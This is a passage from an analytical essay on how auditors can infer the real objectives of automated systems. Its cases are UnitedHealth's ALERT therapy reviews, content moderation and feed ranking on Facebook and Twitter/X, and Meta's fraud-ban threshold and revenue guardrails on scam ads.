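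Error is a less convincing explanation for the agency's later conduct. Kohl reports that, years after apologising for false accusations, the agency was still collecting on fraud findings that had become "final". By then it knew that such findings were usually wrong. The state did give up some future income when the legislature cut the penalty from 400% to 100%.

### UnitedHealth's therapy reviews

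UnitedHealth Group's ALERT (Algorithms for Effective Reporting and Treatment) began as a way to find patients at risk of suicide or substance use, according to ProPublica (2024). In 2008 Congress passed a parity law that stopped insurers from limiting mental health care more strictly than medical care. Insurers could no longer impose separate caps on therapy sessions, but they could still refuse to pay for treatment they judged medically unnecessary. As costs rose, United used ALERT to look for patients it thought were having too much therapy. Ed Jones, who had helped develop ALERT, called this "perverting a process that was really pretty good".

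According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Complaint for ERISA Violations* (2021), ALERT had more than 50 algorithms, nine of which could lead to a denial of outpatient care. Four were based only on how often a patient had therapy, and the "high utilization" flag went off after 21 visits in six months. Uninterrupted weekly therapy, which comes to 26 sessions in six months, was enough to trigger it. Other flags picked out therapists, such as those who worked more than eight hours a day or gave most of their clients the same diagnosis. ProPublica reports that ALERT flagged up to 15% of outpatients.

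A flag did not stop payment by itself. A "care advocate", a licensed clinician working for United, first called the therapist to ask about the treatment plan. If the advocate thought the care unnecessary and the therapist wouldn't change it, the case went to a psychologist or other doctoral-level reviewer, who could end coverage. These reviews usually lasted less than 12 minutes.

ALERT has no published error rate comparable to Michigan's. Regulators said that United denied more than 34,000 therapy sessions in New York between 2013 and 2020, worth $8 million, but their court filings did not specifically address whether the denials met medical guidelines. Former care advocates told ProPublica that they rarely came across inappropriate care. Regulators also alleged that United paid advocates bonuses for productivity and pushed them to get treatment modified, or refer the therapist for review,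 in 20% of their cases. Such a target is good evidence about the objective because it sets the proportion of suspect cases before anyone has read the files.

United calculated that each use of ALERT saved about $330 per member, according to the regulators. In "fully insured" plans, United pays the claims, so it kept the savings. In "self-funded" plans, the employer pays the claims and United administers them, so United gained indirectly, because lower projected costs made its services easier to sell.

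United denied the allegations. Stempel (2021) reported for Reuters that when United settled in August 2021, it said it no longer used the challenged practices and was committed to providing care. Controlling unnecessary spending is also a legitimate part of an insurer's work, and employers want it done. New York objected partly to the secrecy. According to Manatt's *Mental Health Parity Update*, a law firm's account of the cases, the state alleged that United had misled members by not disclosing that ALERT's purpose was to find treatment to change or end. This is closer to an allegation of pretext than anything in the Michigan records.

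### Would the same behaviour be flagged elsewhere?

Investigators compared ALERT with United's treatment of medical care, so they did not have to work out how much therapy each patient needed. The parity rules require an insurer's processes and standards for limiting mental health care to be comparable to those for medical care, and no stricter in practice. United applied ALERT to all outpatient psychotherapy. For medical care, it checked only a few services for unusually heavy use, such as physical therapy and chiropractic, and left out other recurring ones, such as speech therapy and home health care. In written answers released with those of the federal Medicare and Medicaid agency, CMS (2024), the Labor Department said that United's programme had failed this "fundamental test".

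This comparison is good evidence that United treated mental health care more harshly, but weaker evidence about whether it aimed to save money. Speech therapy also costs an insurer money, so a company that cared only about costs might have flagged it too. Perhaps United thought psychotherapy was easier to cut, or harder to judge because it often has no obvious end point.

To test whether a flag serves to save money, an auditor should compare outcomes for similar behaviour when the system's owner gains financially from a flag and when it doesn't. For ALERT, an auditor could compare patients with the same diagnosis and number of sessions in fully insured plans, where United itself paid for care, and in self-funded plans. If reviewers denied more care in the fully insured plans, savings would be the likelier explanation. Equal denial rates wouldn't rule out a savings motive, because United also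 had an indirect financial interest in the self-funded plans.

Comparing this use of ALERT with its original purpose would be better still. The records that show too many sessions could also reveal that a suicidal patient has stopped attending, and acting on that would usually cost United money. An auditor could compare how many calls advocates made about each kind of patient and check whether managers set targets for both.

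### After the settlement

The U.S. Department of Labor's *United Behavioral Health, United Healthcare Insurance Co. plans to pay $15.6M* announced the settlement in August 2021. In the same release, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, called the denials "both unlawful and dangerous". Most of the money was for a separate practice, United's lower reimbursement for therapists who were not physicians. ALERT accounted for $3.6 million in payments to members and about $1 million in penalties, together less than the value of the sessions United had denied in New York alone.

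United admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to stop denying care through ALERT in self-funded plans nationwide and in the New York plans that the settlement covered, but the terms expressly allowed a different review programme. ProPublica found that United had set one up by 2024. The new programme, Outpatient Care Engagement, had ALERT's former director in charge, a nearly identical script and the same phone number. Its main threshold was more than 30 sessions in eight months. Uninterrupted weekly therapy still exceeds that, but after about seven months instead of five. In internal documents, the company estimated that its strategy for managing such outliers would contribute to savings of up to $52 million. It also set a target of 160 medical necessity reviews per employee, and staff averaged 180.

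A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that runs the reviews, said the programme was separate from ALERT, complied with the law and helped patients get safe, effective and affordable care. Some of the reviews are milder than ALERT's. For routine therapy in about 20 state Medicaid programmes, which cover people on low incomes, advocates hold "consultations" with therapists. Tennessee's Medicaid programme said these were voluntary and did not lead to denials.

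Optum used the stricter kind of review, which can end in a denial, for routine therapy in plans that combine Medicare and Medicaid. The federal parity law covers the Medicaid plans but not the combined ones. An effort to save money wherever the law allowed would explain why the combined plans got stricter reviews, which differences in patients' needs don't readily explain. But Optum also used strict reviews for psychological testing and autism therapy under Medicaid, which doesn't fit this pattern. A company that sincerely believed in its reviews might also have limited them to plans where they were legal, but it would have had less reason to set a quota for them.

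## Do content moderation and feed ranking protect users or engagement?

Social media companies such as Facebook and X (formerly Twitter) sell advertising, so they gain when people use their services more, unlike an insurer such as United, which saves money when people use less of its service. They run two kinds of automated system that they present as good for users. Content moderation removes or restricts posts such as threats and hate speech, and feed ranking decides which of the remaining posts each person sees first. Either can also serve engagement, the industry's word for clicks, replies, shares and time spent.

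### What an advertising-funded platform would remove

A company that did not care about its users would still moderate content, because abuse drives some of them away. *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, by Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, models that incentive. The model assumes users are spread evenly along a scale of extremeness, x, from 0 to 1. A user at x gets a benefit of αx from posting, so extreme users enjoy it most. Reading is worth v to everyone, minus a penalty for each post more extreme than the reader's own. The platform picks a cut-off and removes every post above it, and the people who wrote those posts leave.

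If advertisers pay a fixed sum per user, the platform wants as many users as possible. It moderates only if α is below √(2v), and it sets the cut-off at √(2v). If v is 0.32, the cut-off is 0.8. When α is 0.2, an unmoderated platform attracts only 57% of potential users, because milder users stay away. Removing the most extreme fifth brings in everyone else, raising the audience to 80%. When α is 1, people enjoy posting so much that 83% join without any moderation, so the platform does best by leaving everything up, even though the worst posts are just as extreme as when α is 0.2.

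An advertising platform moderates in more circumstances but less strictly than either a subscription platform, whose cut-off would be about 0.46 in the first example, or a planner who maximises everyone's welfare. Liu and colleagues also find that an advertising platform may gain nothing from a more accurate classifier, because better detection can shrink its user base. When executives blame poor moderation on immature technology, as they often do, an auditor should therefore check how much the company spends on improving it.

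*Content Moderation and Advertising in Social Media Platforms* (Madio and Quinn, 2024) adds advertisers' preferences to the problem. Stricter moderation makes the site safer for brands, but it shrinks the audience if users enjoy the unsafe material. In the simplest version of the model, the platform removes nothing if λ < rφ, where λ is an advertiser's reputational loss from unsafe content, r is the advertiser's revenue per user reached, and φ is users' enjoyment of the unsafe content. In that case, advertisers would lose more from the smaller audience than they would gain in reputation. When Tumblr banned pornography in late 2018, partly to keep it away from advertisements, the site lost nearly 30% of its traffic.

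Whether the platform removes too much or too little depends mainly on how strongly users feel about unsafe content. It removes too much when users hardly care about the content but advertisers could lose a lot from it. It tends to remove too little when users enjoy the content, because leniency attracts them. It can also remove too little when users strongly dislike the content, because a cleaner site draws more advertisements, which annoy them. These comparisons ignore any pleasure people take in unsafe content. Counting it would make moderation excessive in more cases. Neither model covers harmful advertisers, such as those who run scam advertisements on Meta's platforms.

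Based on these models, auditors can look for a difference between protecting users and protecting brands in how a platform treats harmless material that advertisers avoid. Madio and Quinn mention a firm that helps brands stay away from news of plane crashes and natural disasters. If a platform restricts such news as heavily as it restricts threats, brand safety is the better explanation. Rules that suddenly tighten after an advertiser boycott are weaker evidence, since a boycott can also alert a company to real harm.

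### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour posts from friends and family over those from publishers and brands, according to Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). He said the change was for users' well-being. In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, described the aim as more connection with people and less "consuming media in isolation". The company called the activity it wanted to encourage "meaningful social interactions".

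Facebook's ranking formula couldn't measure meaning directly, so it counted interactions. Axios (2018) reported that the company would stop using time spent as a measure of success and look instead at engagement such as comments. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), which draws on leaked documents, reports that Facebook decided in 2017 to count each emoji reaction, such as "love", "sad" or "angry", five times as much as a like. Under that weighting alone, a post with 30 angry reactions would score 150 points and a post with 100 likes would score 100.

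The formula did not single out anger, because it gave every new reaction the same five points. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises the Washington Post's framing on this ground. The Cato Institute adds that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", and that choosing a rarer emoji is a stronger sign of interest than a default like. These are fair points, and they make a deliberate plan to spread rage unlikely. But they concern each emoji's total influence, while the harm depended on which posts ranked higher because of angry reactions.

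The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* describes an early warning from a Facebook employee that the weights given to emoji reactions could produce more controversial than agreeable content and let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. Facebook reduced the weight of all the reactions to four likes in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news, and in 2020 the company cut the weight of "angry" to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity on the site did not change, according to Nieman Lab (2021). Facebook said it was working to understand which posts give people bad experiences, including posts with unusually many angry reactions, so that it could show fewer of them.

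This looks like metric drift. The formula used interactions as a proxy for well-being, and it rewarded some posts that drew many interactions but probably did little for well-being. The evidence about motive is mixed. *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (Huddleston, 2018) reports that Facebook publicised a fall in the time people spent on the site, which a company interested only in time would be unlikely to welcome. But the report came less than three weeks after Zuckerberg's announcement, too soon to show much about the new ranking.

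Facebook's long delay in fixing the angry reaction is weak evidence of greed. The fix did not reduce activity, so even a company pursuing engagement could have made it in 2017. Inertia, or a mistaken belief that the fix would reduce activity, explains the delay at least as well. An auditor would learn more from Facebook's response to a proposed change that was good for users but did reduce activity.

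### An outside audit of Twitter's feed

The Facebook evidence came from a leak. Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied Twitter without the company's help in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which stopped them from selecting convenient results later.

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American adults through an online platform for paid research tasks. Participants had to use Twitter at least a few times a week, follow at least 50 accounts and use Chrome. They could take part once in each of four waves, and did so 1,730 times in total.

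At the time of the study, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for two minutes. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their ranked feed while an overlay hid the page. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed, which is what a chronological feed would have shown. They left out advertisements. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

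The table gives the main differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the answers normally vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
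| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side after reading | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

An earlier version of *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* gives some of these results as percentages. Anger was already common in the chronological feed, where 52% of political tweets expressed it, and ranking raised the share to 62%. Hostility towards the other side rose from 38% to 46%. The researchers got similar results when they used the language model GPT-4 instead of readers to label the tweets.

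The last two rows of the table matter most for identifying the ranking's objective. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. If ranking had increased that time by finding what people want, they should also have preferred its tweets. They preferred them only slightly overall, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection.

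Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each participant's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. However, the improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely solved this problem, though Twitter could choose from far more than 20 tweets.

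The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users, and filling in a survey about 20 tweets is unlike scrolling past them. The questions also measured immediate reactions. A separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on political polarisation over periods of up to three months.

A reanalysis of the same data raises the possibility that ranking also served to increase the reach of the site's owner. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) matched right-leaning participants with similar left-leaning ones. Of the 376 people in the matched sample, 94 saw Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter a few months earlier, in their chronological feeds, and 179 saw him in their ranked feeds. Ranking increased the visibility of right-leaning accounts more than left-leaning ones, even in Democrats' feeds. That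 advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how agitating the accounts' posts were, whether Musk had replied to or retweeted them, and whether they were verified. The pattern can therefore be explained without political favouritism. Musk's own gain is harder to interpret, because a famous account attracts engagement anyway.

### Replies and users' values on X

For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They asked the users how much they cared about each of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. A language model then labelled the values expressed in posts from their feeds.

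The researchers compared each person's order of these values with the values in posts from accounts the person followed, and with the values that made a post more likely to reach the ranked "For You" feed. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. The correlation was 0.30 for followed accounts, so people mostly follow accounts that share their values. It was −0.15 for the feed ranking, so the ranking tended to promote posts expressing values the person cared about less. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

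Replies may explain the mismatch. People generally liked or reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If replies had that weight and all other engagement counted the same as a like, replies would supply about two thirds of the total score. A Democrat who keeps arguing with posts she dislikes could therefore cause the system to show her more of them.

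That mechanism is plausible but unproven. The detailed engagement data came from one day and covered 961 labelled events by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. The correlations are also modest. They describe a tendency in the ranking, and many promoted posts will have suited the people who saw them.

### What the chronological comparison can establish

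Both studies compare the ranked feed with the feed the same person would have seen at the same moment without ranking. This rules out the defence that a feed is angry only because the person chose angry accounts. Auditors also need nothing from the platform except a way to collect the posts.

The comparison suggests that the ranking is optimized for engagement in practice, because it includes cases where the posts that get the most engagement differ from the posts users want. In the Twitter audit, those cases were political tweets. But the outside researchers measured only what users wanted. The evidence that ranking increased time spent came from Twitter's own experiments, which is one reason auditors want access to company data.

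A chronological feed isn't neutral either, because it favours accounts that post often and because earlier recommendations may have influenced whom a person follows. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 5,000 users in which switching on the "For You" feed moved political opinions in a conservative direction, and the shift persisted after people went back to a chronological feed. If ranking has lasting effects like these, comparing ranked and chronological feeds could understate its influence. Twitter's ranked feed could also include accounts the user did not follow, so part of the difference in the 2023 audit may come from which accounts the tweets came from. The 2026 study reduced this problem by looking at which posts X promoted from accounts the user followed.

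Auditors can learn more by comparing the ranked feed with another feed the company could have built. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports experiments, with 141 and 250 people, on controls that let users weight different values in their feeds. The users could build feeds that reflected their values, and these differed substantially from the engagement-ranked ones. Such feeds are therefore technically possible, at least on a small scale.

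Platforms can still partly blame error. Clicks are plentiful, while few people answer surveys or press "show less", so a system that predicts what users say they want has less data to learn from. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts on seven large platforms, who agreed that many companies already use predicted survey answers in their rankings and that doing so can improve user retention. The companies can therefore measure satisfaction to a limited extent, and they choose how much weight to give it.

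### Is showing people what they click on a way of serving them?

A platform can reply that clicks are the best evidence of what people want. Economists have long tended to trust choices over survey answers, partly because people may tell a researcher what sounds respectable. Someone who says she wants careful policy analysis but reads celebrity gossip every evening may like gossip. On this view, a company that overrides her clicks is paternalistic.

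The Twitter audit gives this defence some support. Participants rated the ranked feed slightly higher overall. Ranking also raised the share of political tweets from the other side from 11% to 16%, while sorting by stated preference lowered it. People who ask for a feed they approve of may therefore be asking to hear less from their opponents. Replying to a post one finds cruel can also be a way of acting on one's values, even though it would appear as a mismatch in a correlation between values and posts.

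*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. If the same holds for social media, people enjoy click-based ranking but think less of the service afterwards. The company could also lose users in the long run, so even a selfish owner would have a reason to change the ranking.

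The defence that engagement shows what users want is weakest for angry replies, and X's staff seem to have thought so too. After the 2026 study appeared, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier said that a month earlier X had multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 when the post came from a friend, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. X would have had no reason to make this change if it took every reply as a request for more of the same. If the change also reduced the time people spent on X, and X kept it anyway, that would be good evidence that X values users' experience apart from engagement, but Bier gave no figure for time spent.

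## What does the threshold for banning suspected fraudsters reveal?

Bier gave no figure for what X's change cost the company. Such figures exist for another protective system, the software that Facebook's owner, Meta, uses to find fraudulent advertisers. They come from internal Meta documents that Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters described in late 2025. Meta estimated in December 2024 that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, and it earned about $7 billion a year from them. It also projected that all ads for scams and banned goods, a broader category, would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view" and that the 10% estimate was too high because it included many legitimate ads. He declined to give a newer figure.

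The software estimates the probability that each advertiser is committing fraud, and Meta bans only those with an estimate of at least 95%. As with the hypothetical drowsiness detector, the threshold is evidence of how the company weighs banning an honest advertiser against failing to ban a fraudulent one. This is the simplest kind of revealed-preference inference because it relies on a single choice rather than a pattern across many.

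### From a threshold to a ratio of costs

Let p be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster. Let L be the loss from leaving a fraudster active and B the loss from banning an honest advertiser, both as Meta counts them. Leaving the advertiser alone costs pL on average, and banning it costs (1 − p)B. A company that wants to keep its losses down therefore bans when

pL > (1 − p)B.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(B + L) > B, so the threshold is B/(B + L). At a threshold of 0.95, 0.95L = 0.05B, so B is 19 times L. Meta therefore acts as though one mistaken ban were as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters active. A threshold of 50% would imply that the two mistakes were equally bad, and one of 80% would imply that a mistaken ban was four times as bad as leaving a fraudster active.

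A ratio of 19 is high but not absurd. A ban can ruin a small business that finds its customers on Facebook, and Meta makes such mistakes in large numbers. According to Focus Taiwan's *90 percent of suspended social media accounts restored* (2026), Taiwan's digital ministry said Meta had promised to find and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. But if a typical fraudster takes $10,000 from users and Meta counts the full loss, a mistaken ban would have to do $190,000 of damage to justify the threshold.

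The calculation also assumes that the software's probabilities are accurate. If only 80% of the advertisers who score 0.95 are fraudsters, Meta is acting on a ratio of 4, whatever its managers believe. If 99% are, the ratio is 99. An auditor could check by investigating a random sample of accounts that scored close to the threshold.

### Adding the revenue

The rule so far leaves out what the fraudster pays Meta. Let R be the revenue Meta gives up when it bans an advertiser, and suppose for simplicity that R is the same for honest and fraudulent ones. B now covers only the other costs of a mistaken ban, such as the damage to the business. Meta loses R whoever it bans, so it bans when

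pL > (1 − p)B + R,

and the threshold becomes (B + R)/(B + L). Any combination in which B = 19L − 20R produces a threshold of 95%. The table sets L at 100 and shows four of them.

| Lost revenue (R) | Other cost of a mistaken ban (B) | Loss from an active fraudster (L) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,900 | 100 | 95% |
| 50 | 900 | 100 | 95% |
| 90 | 100 | 100 | 95% |
| 95 | 0 | 100 | 95% |

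A company in the first row ignores revenue and places extreme weight on avoiding harm to honest businesses. A company in the last row values honest businesses only as customers, and it bans an advertiser once the expected harm exceeds the revenue. Both companies ban the same accounts, so an auditor can't tell from the threshold alone which one Meta resembles. This is an identifiability problem because the threshold gives the auditor one equation with two unknown ratios.

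The absolute size of L is also unknown. The table would look the same if users lost 1,000 to a fraudster and Meta counted only a tenth of that loss.

R is also smaller than the amount a fraudster spends on ads. Meta sells its ad space by auction, so when it removes one bidder, another usually takes the space at a somewhat lower price. Meta would therefore lose less than the $7 billion a year it earns from high-risk ads if it removed them.

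### How Meta treated its biggest advertisers

To choose between the rows, an auditor needs cases in which revenue varies. Suppose a bigger advertiser brings in more revenue, reaches more potential victims if it is fraudulent, and suffers more from a mistaken ban, all in proportion to its spending. Then R, L and B grow by the same factor, and the threshold stays at 95% for advertisers of every size.

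Meta's limits varied with the size of the advertiser. According to a 2024 document, Meta blocked a small advertiser only after it had received at least eight flags for financial fraud. Other documents describe "High Value Accounts" that could receive more than 500 strikes without Meta shutting them down. Reuters reports no specific reply from Meta on these limits.

One innocent explanation for the limits is that accounts running more ads will collect more mistaken strikes. An account with 500 strikes has the same strike rate as one with eight if it runs about 63 times as many ads. An auditor should therefore divide strikes by ads before calling the limits lenient.

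That defence is weak in the case of Beijing Tengze Technology, which was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers. Meta found in 2024 that more than half of the company's ads broke its rules against deceptive practices, but kept it as a customer and charged it higher prices. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties, without saying when.

The most useful cases are those in which Meta had little doubt that an advertiser was guilty. As p approaches 1, the term (1 − p)B approaches zero, so concern for honest advertisers no longer explains a decision to do nothing. In May 2025, in a sample of Chinese advertising, Meta's staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month. Most of the spending came from accounts belonging to favoured agencies, whose suspect ads stayed up until a human reviewed them. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague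 said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing only accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the $28 million.

Punishing an agency could also hurt its honest clients, so B does not disappear entirely here. But the employee gave revenue as the reason, which fits the lower rows of the table much better than the first. Stone said the figures in the document were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

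### A limit on lost revenue

Under a more general rule in a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions in the first half of that year that could cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue. Meta took in $90 billion in those six months, so the limit was about $135 million. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails," and noted that the limit covered both scam ads and "benign" ones that Meta had blocked by mistake.

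Under a binding limit of this kind, a team that has used up its allowance can't ban another fraudster, even at p = 1. A company in the first row of the table would have no reason to adopt such a limit, because it attaches no value to the revenue. If it wanted to protect honest advertisers, it would limit only the revenue it blocked from them. At a threshold of 95%, with accurate scores and advertisers of similar size, honest advertisers would account for at most about 5% of the revenue lost through bans, or less than $7 million of the $135 million. Their share could be larger if the team also blocked individual ads on weaker evidence.

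Stone replied that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. If so, it was a forecast of how much revenue enforcement would cost, and is weak evidence of Meta's priorities. Some of Meta's plans fit this account. Executives aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a fall of 2.8 percentage points, which is nearly 19 times the supposed limit. However, the planned cut is compatible with a 0.15% limit if other bidders replace most of the lost revenue.

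An auditor could test Stone's account by checking whether managers shelved measures they expected to work as losses neared $135 million. If they did, the figure was a limit in practice. The question may come up in court, because Santa Clara County, California, alleges that Meta used its guardrails to block scam-reduction efforts that cost too much, according to The Next Web's *Santa Clara County sues Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram*.

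### Charging suspects more

Since 2024, Meta has used what it calls "penalty bids" against suspected fraudsters who fall below the 95% threshold, making them pay more to win an ad auction. They win fewer auctions, so fewer people see their ads.

This third option makes the threshold look less extreme. Suppose the surcharge prevents half of the harm a fraudster would do, and harms an honest suspect a tenth as much as a ban would. Moving from a surcharge to a ban then prevents only another 0.5L of harm if the suspect is guilty, and does another 0.9B of harm if the suspect is innocent. Still leaving revenue aside, a threshold of 95% implies that B is about 10.6 times L, down from 19.

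The surcharge could also be a way to profit from suspects. Internal documents described the financial effect as mixed because Meta would sell fewer scam ads but earn more from each. Stone said the goal was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and said tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue overall. If those tests were sound, Meta kept a measure that reduced fraud and cost it money, which is evidence that it gives some weight to users' losses.

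It is harder to say how much the surcharge protected users. Scams that take the most from each victim can best afford the surcharge, so users' losses may fall by less than the number of scam ads they see. Meta's ad personalisation also tends to show more scam ads to people who have clicked on one. An auditor would want figures for users' losses before and after the surcharge, and would ask why Meta did not require suspected fraudsters to prove their identity before their ads ran.

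### The fall and return of banned ads from China

China bars its citizens from Facebook but lets Chinese companies advertise on it to people abroad. These advertisers paid Meta $18.4 billion in 2024, and Meta calculated that about 19% of this came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Meta set up a team that cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024 through stricter enforcement. According to a document from late 2024, the team was then "asked to pause" its work after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", meaning Mark Zuckerberg. Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen back to about 16%.

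The first change, a drop in these ads' share from 19% to 9% within six months, is good evidence that Meta could detect them. On 2024 revenue, that difference is about $1.8 billion a year, before counting what other advertisers would pay for the same space. Meta therefore also had a substantial financial reason to stop reducing the share.

The return is weaker evidence about motive. Fraudsters adapt, so some of the improvement might have faded even if the team had continued. Stone said that Meta had always intended the team to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its disbanding and had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China. Stone later said that Meta had dropped its aim of bringing Chinese ads up to the standard of the rest of the world to concentrate on the most harmful scams.

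A shortage of staff could explain why Meta closed the team, but not why it lifted its freeze on verifying new Chinese ad agencies. Meta had imposed the freeze in 2023 because of the harm these agencies caused, and keeping it would have taken hardly any work. According to one document, Meta lifted it after the pivot to "unlock" revenue. Meta then found that half of the advertising from newly verified agencies, worth $240 million a year, broke its safety rules. Stone pointed out that Meta reimposed the freeze in late 2024 because of this misconduct. Meta was apparently willing to accept more fraud for more revenue, but only up to a limit.

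### Taiwan raises the price of inaction

These inferences would be firmer if somebody changed one of the costs and watched how Meta responded. Taiwan came close to doing this. In 2023 it ordered platforms to verify the identity of anyone advertising financial products. Meta asked for more time and then failed to satisfy the regulators, according to the Reuters report carried in Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). In 2024 the regulators demanded that platforms verify all advertisers. The duty took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the law firm Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*.

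Meta's staff wrote that regulators had threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. They calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's total profits in Taiwan, and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta had estimated that rule-breaking ads made up 18% of its business in Taiwan, or $342 million a year, which implies total annual sales of about $1.9 billion. Fines for about 10,600 unverified scam ads would have equaled a year's sales. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reported in September 2026 that Meta had removed 10.9 million scam ads there since March 2024.

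Meta rushed to comply before the deadline. The threat had not made verification any easier, so feasibility can't have been the main reason for the earlier delay. According to Meta's own documents, it could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks. Google began verifying its advertisers in 2020 and had covered more than 90% of them by 2025.

Meta's compliance reveals much less about how highly it values its users. Suppose, with invented figures, that verification in Taiwan costs Meta $50 million a year in checks and lost revenue. Meta's initial refusal would show that it valued preventing the harm at less than $50 million. If it then agreed when the fines could pass $1 billion, that would show only that preventing the harm and avoiding the fines were together worth more than $50 million to it, which would be true whether it valued preventing the harm at $1 million or $49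 million. A smaller threat would reveal more. If Meta gave in when it expected fines of just $5 million, it must have valued preventing the harm at $45 million or more.

The fines Taiwan has imposed were far below the threatened rate. The first, in May 2025, was NT$500,000 (about $16,600) for each of two ads whose backers Meta had failed to disclose (Taipei Times, 2025). A second was NT$15 million for 23 cases (Taipei Times, 2025), or about $22,000 a case. *MODA Accelerates Takedown of Fraudulent Content by Digitizing Workflows* (Ministry of Digital Affairs) describes a further fine of NT$2.5 million for removing fraudulent ads too slowly. Meta blamed the delay on paper notices, from which its staff had to copy web addresses by hand and confused characters such as 1 and l. The ministry fined Meta anyway but also moved local governments to electronic notices, so it evidently accepted that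 part of the problem was ordinary error.

Taiwan's verification requirement is only a rough natural experiment, meaning an outside change whose effect can be observed without running a trial. In Meta's tests, verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. The ministry reported much larger falls over a year, 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation, but it had also introduced its own AI scanning and a portal for public complaints. Comparing Taiwan with its neighbours would not isolate the effect of verification either. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same ads more often in other countries, so verification in Taiwan increased scam ads in the comparison group.

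This rerouting also made compliance cheaper, because Meta recovered much of the lost revenue elsewhere. Worldwide verification would leave no unverified markets to reroute the ads to. Meta estimated that introducing it would cost about $2 billion and could reduce total revenue by up to 4.8%, which on 2024 sales is $7.9 billion a year. Its documents describe a "reactive only" policy of accepting universal verification where the law requires it. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside more effective tools, and that 70% of Meta's revenue already came from advertisers it considered verified.

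The documents mostly describe a company that verified advertisers where regulators threatened it rather than where scams did the most harm. In late 2024 Meta's executives planned to concentrate on countries where they feared regulatory action soon, and one document records a decision to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was Meta's policy.

### Did the number of scams fall?

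Meta's main evidence that its approach worked is a decline in complaints. Stone said in November 2025 that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% worldwide over 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far that year. By May 2026, Meta's figure for all of 2025 was more than 159 million, according to Fortune (2026).

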